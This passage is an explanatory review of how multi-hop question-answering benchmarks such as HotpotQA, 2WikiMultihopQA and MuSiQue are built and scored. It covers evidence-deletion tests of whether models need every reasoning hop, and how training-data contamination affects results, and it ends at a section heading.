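# Multi-hop reasoning failures in large language models: contamination, unchecked reasoning chains and types of error

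## What multi-hop questions are and how the benchmarks score them

Multi-hop question answering requires a system to combine several facts, and it cannot look for the later facts until it has found the earlier ones. To answer "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", for example, a system must work out that the person is Thom Yorke before it can look up his date of birth. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) give this example in *HotpotQA*. They set out to build a large collection of such questions, and argued that a system could answer most questions in an earlier reading test by matching each one against a single sentence.

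Researchers now mostly put these questions to large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. They test the models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with reference answers that anyone can use to score a system. Three are used often: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. All three draw on Wikipedia and are still in use. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on them in *Where Reasoning Diverges*.

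### One question, two hops

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced 2WikiMultihopQA in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*. They illustrate the task with the question "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?" and two short passages. The first is about the 7th earl and names his parents, John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter, and Elizabeth Brownlow, but not his grandfather. The second is about the 6th earl and names his parents, John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter, and Anne Cavendish. The reader has to find the 7th earl's father in the first passage, then find that man's father, the 5th earl, in the second.

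Each of these steps, in which the reader finds one fact and uses it to find the next, is a hop. The 6th earl is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links one hop to the next. Each hop also corresponds to a sub-question that a reader could answer separately ("Who was the 7th earl's father?", then "Who was the 6th earl's father?"). "Gold" means marked as correct by the makers of a benchmark, and the gold chain is the sequence of facts that they meant the question to require. Here it has two links, which Ho and colleagues also write as triples (subject, relation, object): (7th earl, father, 6th earl) and (6th earl, father, 5th earl). A distractor is a passage supplied with the question that is not part of the gold chain, such as an article on another peer.

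The word "hop" has more than one meaning. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) counts the texts a reader must move between, regardless of how many inferences the reader must make. In the earls example, the number of texts equals the number of inferences. The two numbers differ when one passage holds both facts, and then counting inferences is more useful for finding where the reasoning went wrong.

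### How the three benchmarks came about

Yang and colleagues took the first paragraph of every article in the English Wikipedia and recorded which articles linked to which, since a link usually makes the linked article a natural bridge entity. In pilot studies with arbitrary sets of paragraphs, crowd workers had mostly found nothing sensible to ask. For the dataset, workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk saw two linked paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences that led to the answer, known in the dataset as supporting facts. One question is about the former band of a musician in Mother Love Bone who died shortly before its album "Apple" came out. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the supporting facts are five sentences spread over two paragraphs.

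About a quarter of the sampling was for comparison questions, such as "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" These have no bridge entity, so the reader can do the two look-ups in either order and then compare the results.

HotpotQA has 112,779 questions. Yang and colleagues suspected that some were too easy, so they assigned 18,089 mostly single-hop questions to training, along with 56,814 that their baseline model already answered with confidence. The development set and the two test sets, of 7,405 questions each, come from the remainder. In a manual check of 100 questions from these sets, they judged that 6 needed only one paragraph and 2 had no answer. Later work that removes passages and checks whether scores drop suggests that the problem is larger than their check found.

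The benchmark has two settings, each with its own test set. In the distractor setting, the model receives ten shuffled paragraphs, of which two are gold and eight were retrieved for the question by a word-matching search. In the full-wiki setting, it has to find the relevant paragraphs among the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them.

Ho and colleagues used a program to generate 192,606 questions of four types. The program filled hand-made templates with entries from Wikidata, a public database of triples that accompanies Wikipedia.

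| Type | Example from the paper | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln? | 57,989 |
| Compositional | Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film? | 86,979 |
| Inference | Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln? | 7,478 |
| Bridge-comparison | Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet? | 40,160 |

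Compositional and inference questions both chain two triples, but an inference question uses a single term for both relations. For example, it asks for someone's "maternal grandfather", which combines "mother" and "father", and never mentions the mother. Ho and colleagues used 28 rules for combining relations in this way. For both types, the program checked that the first passage mentions the bridge entity but not the answer, and that the second passage contains the answer. Most questions come with ten paragraphs, as in HotpotQA, and the distractors are about the same kinds of thing as the gold passages.

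Every question also comes with its triples, labelled "evidence". These are more explicit than HotpotQA's marked sentences because they state the relation at each hop, but the text does not always support them. The program matched a triple to a text by finding the first sentence that contained the right name, and it could not tell whether that sentence expressed the right relation. For example, Wikidata records Hrant Dink as the husband of Rakel Dink, but the sentence the program found says only that she heads the Hrant Dink Foundation. Ho and colleagues checked 100 training questions by hand and found eight such mismatches.

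Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) created MuSiQue because they were dissatisfied with both predecessors. They discuss a HotpotQA question that asks which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for. The intended bridge entity is Kurt Vonnegut, but only one person in the supplied passages is best known for a satirical novel, so a model can find the title without identifying who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A shortcut is a route like this one, which reaches the correct answer but skips at least one hop of the gold chain.

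Trivedi and colleagues use two probabilities to describe the danger that a model skips hops. Suppose a model gets any single hop right with probability *p*, and gets a hop right without the previous hop's result with probability *r*. Working through all *k* hops then succeeds with probability at most *p*^*k*, while jumping to the last hop succeeds with probability up to *r*, however long the chain is. With *p* = 0.9 and four hops, working through the chain succeeds about 66% of the time, so skipping is the better strategy if *r* is higher than that. Trivedi and colleagues wanted questions for which *r* is lower than *p*^*k*, a property they call connected reasoning.

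The benchmark combines single-hop questions from five existing collections. Two questions can be joined if the answer to the first is a named entity, called the bridge entity, that appears in the second. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Models were then trained to answer each second question with the bridge entity blanked out, and the question was discarded if they did too well. Only 26.5% of the second questions survived. A looser filter removed first questions that models could answer without reading any passage.

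They assembled the surviving pairs into chains of two to four hops in six shapes. Some chains are linear, such as "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", which runs from Belfast to Northern Ireland to the pound. Others have branches that meet. Crowd workers then rewrote each chain as one readable question. The result has 24,814 questions, of which 16,899 have two hops, 5,910 have three and 2,005 have four. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. A second version of the dataset adds an unanswerable counterpart for every question.

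Trivedi and colleagues also split the data so that the training and evaluation sets share no sub-questions, intermediate answers or gold passages. This prevents a model from answering evaluation questions by memorising MuSiQue's training set, but a language model trained on Wikipedia may still have memorised the relevant facts.

### Scoring an answer

The usual marks are exact match (EM) and F1. HotpotQA's scoring program, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, first converts the model's answer and the gold answer to lower case, strips the punctuation, deletes "a", "an" and "the", and closes up spare spaces. EM is 1 if the two strings are now identical and 0 if they are not. F1 ignores word order and measures overlap:

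- precision P = words in common / words in the model's answer
- recall R = words in common / words in the gold answer
- F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The reported score is the average over all questions. Here are the scores for three answers to the question about the earls, judged against the six-word gold answer, "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter".

| Model's answer | Correct? | EM | P | R | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
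| John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter | yes | 1 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 1.00 |
| the 5th Earl of Exeter | yes | 0 | 4/4 | 4/6 | 0.80 |
| John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter | no | 0 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0.83 |

The answer in the middle row is an alias for the right man, but EM marks it wrong. F1 gives it partial credit, but gives slightly more to the answer in the bottom row, where a model stopped one hop early and returned the bridge entity. Names in a family or a series share most of their words, so such cases are not rare.

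Other aliases score zero on both measures. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) mention two in *A2Search*, "NDZ" for Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma and "5" for "five". On yes-or-no questions, HotpotQA's program gives zero on both measures to anything except the bare word, so "Yes, both are" fails when the correct answer is "yes". This rule had little effect on systems built in 2018 to output a word or a span of text, but it matters more for language models that give wordier answers.

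One remedy is to store several gold answers. *SQuAD* (2016), the earlier reading test from which Yang and colleagues took both measures, has at least three human answers to each question in its evaluation sets and counts the best match. HotpotQA's program compares a response with a single answer. Ho and colleagues added alternative names and a new scoring program to *2WikiMultihopQA* in December 2020 because Wikidata has several names for one entity, according to the notes in its Alab-NII repository. A score on that benchmark can therefore depend on which program the researcher ran. PyTerrier, a software library for search experiments, also computes F1 with a copy of HotpotQA's formula.

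Some questions have more than one correct answer, which is a more serious problem than spelling variants. One MuSiQue question is about the owner of Rodney Crowell's record label, and identifies Crowell by a song. Its gold answer is Warner Music Group, but Crowell also recorded for a label that Sony owns, so a model can reason correctly to Sony and still score zero. To find such cases, Zhang and colleagues collected the answers of several search systems and had four language models vote on whether the retrieved texts supported them. They found valid alternatives for 19.7% of the MuSiQue questions they evaluated, 11.1% of HotpotQA's and 8.6% of 2WikiMultihopQA's. The voting can err, but people agreed with 96% of the accepted answers in a sample from the training data.

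Many recent papers therefore use a language model to judge whether an answer means the same as the gold one. Zhang and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% over four multi-hop benchmarks under exact matching and 62.7% with a language model as judge. Under exact matching, it led the strongest rival by about two points. Scores from papers that use different scoring methods are not comparable, and a language-model judge also makes errors.

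### Where the model gets its facts

A model can come by the facts in three ways, and a score means something different in each.

When the passages are supplied, as in HotpotQA's distractor setting, the model has to pick out the necessary facts and combine them. When retrieval is required, the model or an attached search engine must also find the passages. This is hard for bridge questions because the second article's title may not appear in the question. The F1 score of Yang and colleagues' baseline on bridge questions fell from 59.1 in the distractor setting to 30.4 in the full-wiki setting. On comparison questions it fell only from 55.1 to 50.7, because those usually name both entities.

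In the closed-book setting, the model sees only the question and must answer from what it learned in training. Zhang and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models with no passages and with several kinds of search over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The figures are the percentages of answers that exactly match a reference answer.

| What the model could use | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
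| Question only | 19.3 | 25.5 | 3.8 |
| One round of search | 31.9 | 25.9 | 6.3 |
| Three fixed rounds of search | 34.3 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Model trained to search repeatedly (ReSearch) | 43.2 | 47.2 | 22.6 |

The top row shows that a small model answers about a fifth of HotpotQA and a quarter of 2WikiMultihopQA correctly without reading any passages. Not all of these correct answers come from memory. Ho and colleagues report that 31.2% of the answers in 2WikiMultihopQA are "yes" or "no", in balanced numbers, so guessing at random on those questions would earn about fifteen points if the evaluation questions have the same mix. Because of MuSiQue's filters, far fewer of its questions can be answered without the passages.

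Scores are far higher when the passages are supplied. Gao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B, another model of that size, scored 59.2% on HotpotQA, 66.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 45.4% on MuSiQue. The newer and larger Qwen3-32B scored 80.8%, 80.8% and 60.8%. They used a language model to grade the answers, so part of the difference from Zhang and colleagues' scores comes from the grading method.

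In any of these settings, the model may or may not write out its reasoning. In a chain of thought, it writes out steps before it answers. For the earls, it might write that the 7th earl's father was the 6th earl, which puts the bridge entity in the text for the next step to use. In latent reasoning, the model answers at once, and any joining of facts has to happen inside the network. When a model answers a closed-book question without written steps, both facts and the link between them must come from its weights, and an observer sees only the answer. Written steps give the observer something to check, though the model's answer may not have depended on them.

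### From a right answer to the right chain

All the scores above assess answers. Researchers usually want to know whether a model can reason over several steps, so they infer from a correct answer that the model followed the gold chain. This looks reasonable for the question about the 7th earl's grandfather, because a wild guess is unlikely to name the 5th earl.

Besides guessing, a model may reach the correct answer by taking a shortcut, as with Vonnegut's novel, by making two mistakes that cancel out, or by remembering it. *CofCA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about the captain of the Argentine team who was born in 1987, which ChatGPT might answer correctly with or without the passages because the relevant facts were in its training data. Exposure during training to the test questions, or to the texts that answer them, is called contamination. How much a correct answer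 proves therefore depends on how often the model would have been correct anyway, which is the *r* of Trivedi and colleagues extended to include memory. Researchers can estimate this rate by removing evidence or by using counterfactual passages, which are rewritten so that their facts are false or invented and no model can recall them. *REALHOP* (2026), for instance, has MuSiQue questions whose answers are newly coined names.

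HotpotQA's marked sentences were an early attempt to close the gap. A system had to return its supporting facts along with its answer, and Yang and colleagues scored the two together. Joint precision is the precision of the answer times the precision of the sentences, joint recall is the same product for recall, and joint F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Joint exact match (EM) is 1 only if both the answer and the sentences match exactly. A system that answers well but points to the wrong sentences scores lower on these joint measures. Their baseline had an F1 of 58.3 for answers alone and a joint F1 of 40.9.

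Supporting-fact scoring checks whether a system can pick out the sentences that a crowd worker picked out. It does not check how the sentences fit together, as *Learning to Explain* (2020) points out, and Ho and colleagues object that sorting sentences into "supporting" and "not supporting" cannot test reasoning at all. It also does not check whether the system used the sentences to reach its answer. *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* (2019) describes a system that chooses its supporting sentences only after it has settled on an answer, using a separately trained component that reads the question and answer together, so those sentences could not have produced the answer. In another case, reproduced in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), a system from the HotpotQA leaderboard gives the right answer but finds only one of the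 two gold facts, with an unrelated sentence in place of the other.

To produce Ho and colleagues' triples, a system has to state each relation, not just point to a sentence. Their baseline scored an F1 of 65.3 on supporting sentences and 14.9 on triples. Some of that drop is due to naming, since the gold triples hold only one name for each person, and human annotators averaged only 75.6 on a sample of 100 questions. Even a perfect set of triples would show only that the system can report the gold chain, not that it used the chain to reach its answer.

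Much of the work on large language models has dropped these checks. Wu and colleagues note that studies testing these models on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA check only whether the final answer is correct.

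## Correct answers that survive the removal of evidence

A researcher can test whether a model needs a fact by deleting it from the supplied passages and asking the question again. If the model still names the 5th earl as the 7th earl's grandfather after the article on the 7th earl is deleted, it did not need that article. Researchers have run versions of this test on multi-hop benchmarks since 2019, and models still answer correctly much more often than one would expect if they needed every fact in the gold chain.

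### How a broken chain can still give the right answer

Whether a reader needs every link of a gold chain depends partly on the other passages that come with the question. Jiang and Bansal (2019) point out in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* that HotpotQA's crowd workers never saw the distractors, so they could not know whether a question would still need both gold passages once it came with eight others.

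Sometimes knowing the type of the answer is enough to find it. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) describes a HotpotQA question that asks for the former name of the animal that a reserve in Congo protects. One gold passage identifies the animal as the bonobo, and the other gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. Only one of the ten passages is about an animal, so a reader can find the name without learning anything about the reserve.

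Matching words can also produce the correct answer without the intended reasoning. Another question asks what Kasper Schmeichel's father was voted in 1992 by the IFFHS, a body that compiles football statistics. The intended bridge entity is Peter Schmeichel, but a reader can find the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", without identifying him by searching the passages for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992".

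A single gold passage may also contain every fact needed to answer the question. Jiang and Bansal give the example of a question about who produced Jennifer Kent's first film as a director. The passage on *The Babadook* states that it was her debut and names the producers.

A passage outside the gold chain may also repeat one of the facts. If a distractor about the 5th earl mentioned his grandson, deleting either gold passage would change nothing. Jiang and Bansal found no HotpotQA distractor that contained everything needed for an answer, but a passage that repeats one link makes up for the loss of that link. A model may also remember the answer from its training.

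Min and colleagues sorted 100 of HotpotQA's bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed both gold passages. In 35, the distractors were too weak to compete with the answer. Another 26 had redundant evidence, such as a question that describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures at length although the company has only one founder. Eight were single-passage questions to begin with, and the remaining four had wrong or ambiguous answers. Jiang and Bansal, who looked only for the word-matching shortcut, found it in 26 of 50 bridge questions.

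### The first tests, on HotpotQA

To see how far a model could get on these shortcuts alone, Min and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to read each paragraph separately and return the answer it gave the highest confidence. This model cannot combine two paragraphs, yet it reached an F1 of 67.1 in the distractor setting, when the best system on the public leaderboard had 69.8. People also did nearly as well without both passages. Graduate students scored 87.4 on 200 bridge questions with all ten paragraphs, and a different group scored 82.1 with one gold paragraph missing. The single-paragraph model did little better than chance, however, on comparison questions that require two look-ups, such as which of two writers was born first.

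Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence without seeing the others. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random pick. The 57.2% figure somewhat overstates how often such a model could answer correctly, because a sentence may contain several candidate answers.

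Neither result shows whether a model that *can* combine passages does so. Jiang and Bansal investigated this by planting misleading passages. Their procedure, AddDoc, copies the gold passage that contains the answer, swaps the answer for a similar word ("Goalkeeper" becomes "Defender") and replaces the bridge entity with the title of an unrelated article. The copy fits the wording of the last hop but has no connection to the first, so it should mislead only a model that skipped the first hop. The exact-match score of a strong model of the time fell from 42.3 to 26.7, and in 96% of the new errors the model's answer overlapped a planted passage.

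Training on such passages brought that model back up to 37.7. Min and colleagues replaced HotpotQA's distractors with the paragraphs that their single-paragraph model rated most likely to contain the answer, which cut its F1 from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining on distractors of the same kind similarly raised it to 60.1. The model still could not combine paragraphs, so it must have learned to use other cues.

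Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, wanted a test that would work on any model. DiRe is short for "disconnected reasoning", in which a model handles the supporting facts separately and never uses one to choose the other. Their example is a question about which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. The supporting facts are that the Cold War began in 1947 and that India became independent the same year. If only one passage mentions a country becoming independent, the model can answer "India" without working out when the Cold War began.

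The DiRe probe runs the question twice, once with each gold passage removed, and keeps the answer in which the model is more confident. Neither run contains both facts, so a correct answer cannot come from joining them. For longer chains, the probe tries every way of splitting the gold passages into two groups and counts the question as solvable by disconnected reasoning if any split works. A model's disconnected score on a question is the lower of its normal score and its probe score. Subtracting the disconnected score from the normal score gives the most that joining facts could have contributed.

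XLNet, a large language model from 2019, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA but kept only 17.5 points after this subtraction, about as many as the much simpler baseline released with HotpotQA. Most of XLNet's apparent progress over the baseline was therefore in disconnected reasoning. To check the probe, Trivedi and colleagues ran it on a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so cannot join facts from different paragraphs. As expected, its score on the probe nearly equalled its normal score.

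Trivedi and colleagues then used these tests to compare MuSiQue with earlier benchmarks. They trained models on 20,000 questions from each benchmark and restricted what the models could see. The figures are answer F1 scores.

| What the model could use | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| All passages but no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
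| The question but no passages | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| DiRe probe | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

A model that never saw the questions still scored 50.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA, presumably because the template-based questions cover the same few relations. MuSiQue is clearly harder to answer from partial input, in large part because of its filters. Without the filter that removes questions with a skippable hop, the one-passage score rose from 32.0 to 59.2.

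### False chains for large language models

These models had all trained on thousands of questions from the benchmark itself, so they could learn its quirks. Large language models usually see only a few examples in the prompt. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested whether such models still used the shortcuts without that training.

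AddDoc's planted passages had greatly lowered the earlier models' scores, but they had no such effect on Meta's Llama-2-13B, which scored 50.3 without them and 51.7 with them. On a set of HotpotQA questions with the passage for the first hop removed, however, the same model still had an F1 of 44.2, compared with 68.7 on the unaltered questions. Bhuiya and colleagues concluded that large language models still skip hops but are less easily misled by a passage that merely resembles the question. An AddDoc passage has no link to anything else in the context, so they built distractors that form a complete but false chain.

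Their method starts from a question that people have split into two sub-questions. One example asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. A program picks a detail it can change without altering what the question is about, here the word "home", and a language model proposes a substitute, "playoff". GPT-4 then writes one passage for each hop of the altered question. The first says the team plays its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and the second says that arena seats 4,500. The correct answer to the original question is 3,677, the capacity of the Androscoggin Bank Colisée. The two new passages replace two of the original distractors, so the model being tested still receives ten passages.

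The table gives F1 scores on the same questions with and without the false chains.

| Model | Original passages | With false chains |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 |
| Longformer, trained on HotpotQA | 82.1 | 62.2 |

The largest drop was in GPT-3.5's score, which fell 45%, from 78.5 to 43.1, with two false chains at once. Bhuiya and colleagues ran GPT-4 on only 250 questions. Its score fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with one false chain and from 91.1 to 77.0 with two.

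Most models did worse when the planted passages formed a complete false chain. Llama-2-13B lost 15.2 points with a complete chain, but 7.0 when the passages came from different false chains and did not connect. The difference was smaller for Mixtral and Llama-2-70B, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with the unconnected passages.

It is less clear that these questions are fair. A team can play a playoff game at home, so the answer to the Maineiacs example depends on a fairly fine distinction. Bhuiya and colleagues checked 232 examples for contradictions and discarded 13. They then gave 49 questions to five people, who saw only the relevant sentences and chose from four or five options. Individual accuracy averaged 70.6%, and pooling the five answers to each question raised it to 84.6%. Bhuiya and colleagues take this as evidence that the false passages do not trouble people. But nobody answered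 the same questions without those passages, so the study cannot show how much they lower human accuracy.

### Deleting one hop at a time

A fall in accuracy shows that a question has become harder. It does not show whether a correct answer depended on each hop. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors* leaves that open, and researchers at Tencent and Peking University took it up in September 2026 in *REALHOP*. They ran every question under three conditions:

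- **Full:** the model receives all the passages.
- **Drop-one:** the researchers delete the evidence for one hop and leave everything else, including the question, as it was. They repeat this for each hop in turn.
- **Control:** they delete about the same amount of text from passages that are not part of the gold chain.

The Control condition is needed because deleting any text, whatever it contained, might lower a model's accuracy. If accuracy holds up under Control but falls under Drop-one, the missing evidence caused the fall.

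From the first two conditions they compute the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR), the share of deletions that turn a correct answer into a wrong one:

BNR = (1/*N*) × Σ*ᵢ* [ (1/*hᵢ*) × Σ*ⱼ* (1 − *Dᵢⱼ*) ]

Here *N* is the number of questions the model answers correctly under Full, *hᵢ* is the number of hops in question *i*, and *Dᵢⱼ* is 1 if the model still answers question *i* correctly without the evidence for hop *j*, and 0 otherwise. Questions the model gets wrong under Full do not count, since the measure tests whether a correct answer survives the removal of evidence. Averaging within each question first keeps a four-hop question from counting twice as much as a two-hop one.

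An invented question from the paper asks which museum displays the manuscript by Alan Reed's son. The three hops are that a certain man is Reed's son, that he wrote *River Notes*, and that *River Notes* is in the North Museum. Suppose a model answers correctly under Full.

| Evidence deleted | Model's answer | 1 − *D* |
|---|---|---|
| Who Reed's son is | North Museum (correct) | 0 |
| Who wrote *River Notes* | wrong | 1 |
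| Where *River Notes* is | wrong | 1 |

The model might still answer correctly after the first deletion because the passages mention only one author of a manuscript. Two of the three deletions make the answer wrong, so the question contributes 2/3. If the only other question had two hops and the model still answered it correctly after each deletion, that question would contribute 0, and the BNR would be 1/3.

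The researchers audited 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, with the passages supplied, using three 2026 models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They also audited 300 of Bhuiya and colleagues' questions, with the false chains in place throughout. The figures are percentages averaged over the three models.

| Questions from | BNR | Accuracy under Full | Accuracy under Control | Accuracy under Drop-one |
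|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA with false chains | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

On HotpotQA, more than four in five deletions left a correct answer correct. The three models hardly differed, with BNRs of 15.6% to 17.2% on HotpotQA, 14.8% to 19.3% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 25.2% to 28.9% on MuSiQue. MuSiQue is again the best of the three datasets, but its questions were filtered using models from around 2021, and the filter evidently does not work for newer ones.

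Lucky guesses account for part of this, because a model that has lost half the evidence will still be right about half the time when a question offers two options. Comparison and bridge-comparison questions make up 51% of 2WikiMultihopQA. If the sample has the same mix, a model that needed every hop and guessed whenever one was missing would have a BNR of about 75% on that benchmark. The measured BNR is 17.0%, so guessing between two options cannot be the main explanation.

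In the last row of the table, models from 2026 answered 87.8% of these questions correctly despite the false chains that had lowered GPT-3.5's score by about a third. Yet about half of the evidence deletions still left their answers correct. High accuracy despite good distractors therefore does not show that a model needs every hop.

### Rebuilding the questions

The researchers then tried to write questions that require every hop. They started from the same 790 MuSiQue questions and made three changes, which they illustrate with the manuscript example.

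First, they renamed the entities. Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, *River Notes* becomes *Winter Letters*, and the North Museum becomes the Harbor Museum. The relations stay the same, but facts about Evan Hale cannot have appeared in any model's training data. The original passages remain as background, with the new facts inserted.

Second, they split some facts in two. They replace the statement that *Winter Letters* is in the Harbor Museum with one that the manuscript is entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue and another that entry E7 is on display at the Harbor Museum. A reader has to combine the two statements to complete that hop.

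Third, they added competing paths that lead all the way to a wrong answer. Evan Hale's nephew also wrote a manuscript, *Cedar Pages*, which is in the West Museum. A model that looks for any manuscript in any museum now finds two, and can choose between them only by distinguishing the son from the nephew. A "Strict" competing path does not match the question at the hop it is meant to protect, but matches it everywhere else. A "Flexible" path may also fail to match at a later hop, for example with a manuscript that a museum stores but does not display.

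Two people checked 100 of the rebuilt questions, and a third settled their disagreements. They accepted 98.

BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while accuracy under Full stayed between 68.5% and 83.5%. BNR also rose by 67 to 70 points among questions that a model got right in both versions, so a change in the set of answered questions does not explain the rise. About 90% or more of correct answers survived the Control deletion and only about 6% survived the loss of a gold passage, so the text had not become generally fragile. The method also worked on 81 questions from FRAMES, a set of questions linked to Wikipedia articles, where BNR rose from 6.6–8.1% to about 89%.

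To see which change was responsible, the researchers rebuilt a sample of 73 questions in stages. They measured BNR on three current models. For six earlier models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, they measured only accuracy, because those models answered too few of the rebuilt questions correctly to give a reliable BNR.

| Version of the questions | BNR | Accuracy, current models | Accuracy, earlier models |
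|---|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 23.3 | 94.9 | 65.5 |
| New names and split facts | 57.9 | 93.0 | 58.8 |
| The same, with Flexible paths | 85.2 | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| The same, with Strict paths | 86.8 | 87.9 | 25.3 |
| The same, with both kinds | 91.3 | 82.8 | 19.5 |

New names and split facts account for half of the rise but barely affect accuracy. The competing paths account for most of the remaining rise and cause nearly all of the difficulty, especially for the earlier models.

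The new names probably contribute less than they appear to. An invented answer such as "Harbor Museum" should appear only in the passage for the last hop, so no model can answer the question once that passage is deleted. In this sample, the last hop accounts for about 41 of the possible 100 points. If every one of those deletions breaks the answer, the 57.9% in the second row includes only about 17 points from the earlier hops, out of a possible 59. By this estimate, deleting an earlier hop broke the answer less than a third of the time, even though the model could not have known the answer beforehand. With both kinds of competing path in the text, the corresponding figure is about 85%, so the competing paths make the earlier hops necessary.

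### What a BNR can and cannot establish

A low BNR shows that a model could produce the answer without the deleted evidence, but it does not show how. If the passage about the reserve is deleted from the bonobo question, a model may still answer "pygmy chimpanzee" because it remembers that the reserve protects bonobos, because another passage says so, or because the remaining text mentions only one animal. The formula counts all three the same. The staged experiment narrows down the cause only a little. Its new names block memory and also make any duplicate statement about the original entity useless, and the researchers introduced the split facts at the same stage, so the table cannot separate these three effects.

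A low BNR also does not show that the model skipped the hop when the evidence was there. A model might follow the whole chain when it is complete and guess when it is not. The prompt in *REALHOP* encourages such guessing because it asks for only the answer and does not offer the option of saying that the passages are insufficient. The paper acknowledges that BNR measures whether an answer survives a deletion, not what the model did internally. DiRe has a similar weakness. Trivedi and colleagues note that it unfairly penalises a model that already knows one of the facts and correctly connects it to the others.

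Falls in accuracy under harder distractors are even weaker evidence of earlier shortcuts, although researchers have often read them as proof. A model that always works through all three hops and gets each one right 95% of the time answers about 86% of questions correctly. If lookalike passages reduce its success at each hop to 85%, it answers about 61% correctly, even though it never took a shortcut. Bhuiya and colleagues' results fit this explanation about as well as the one they propose. On the rebuilt MuSiQue questions, about two thirds of the current models' wrong answers were the exact endpoint of a competing path, which also fits both explanations. A model that confuses a son with a nephew reaches that endpoint whether or not it used to skip that hop.

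A high BNR is more informative when the text contains a competing path, because a model that ignored the relation would often have chosen the wrong one of the two complete chains. But BNR covers only the questions that the model answered correctly. On a version of the test with very long documents, Qwen 3.7 Max had a BNR of 96.5% but answered only 27% of the 216 questions correctly.

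## Contamination: when the answer is already in the training data

A model that still names the 5th earl after a deletion may be recalling him from its training data. This is hard to rule out, because language models train on Wikipedia and all three benchmarks take their passages from it. Some researchers look for signs that a model was trained on the test material. Others replace the material with invented facts and measure how far the scores fall.

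### The question, the passage and the fact

Training data can contain the answer to HotpotQA's question about the birth date of Radiohead's singer in three forms. The first is the test item itself, with the question next to its answer, which a crawler copied from the benchmark's file or a page that reprints it. The second is the passage, the Wikipedia article on Thom Yorke. The third is the fact alone, on any of the many music pages that give Yorke's date of birth.

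Li (2023), in *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*, distinguishes input contamination, where the training data include only the test input, from input-and-label contamination, where they also include its answer. Input-and-label contamination is generally worse because the model can memorise the pair. Neither definition covers training data that state the fact being tested but don't include the test input. Such data need not share any of the test's wording, so a search for that wording may find nothing.

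A multi-hop test with supplied passages is meant to measure whether a model can join facts from those texts. A model that learned Yorke's birthday from a fan page during training can answer without using either passage. A model that learned only that Yorke sings in Radiohead can ignore one of them, which turns a two-hop question into a single look-up. Such exposure does no harm in a test of general knowledge, which is meant to measure what a model has learned. Filtering these facts out of the training data would leave the model ignorant of the world, so the remedy is to change the test.

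Having seen a test item does not help a model with every similar question. *Hubble* (2025) inserted test items, some of them many times, into the training data of a family of language models. On WinoGrande, where the model chooses which of two nouns fits a sentence, the models did not carry over what they had learned from an inserted item to its minimal pair, a near-copy with a different answer. On ELLie, which tests sentences with words left out, ordinary models scored close to zero, but models trained on inserted items got more than half right even among the items that had not been inserted. They had evidently learned something general from the inserted items, perhaps the expected form of the answer. Rewording a multi-hop question should therefore stop a model from relying on a memorised answer, but a model that has seen part of a formulaic benchmark such as 2WikiMultihopQA may also do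 better on the rest.

### Asking the question without the text

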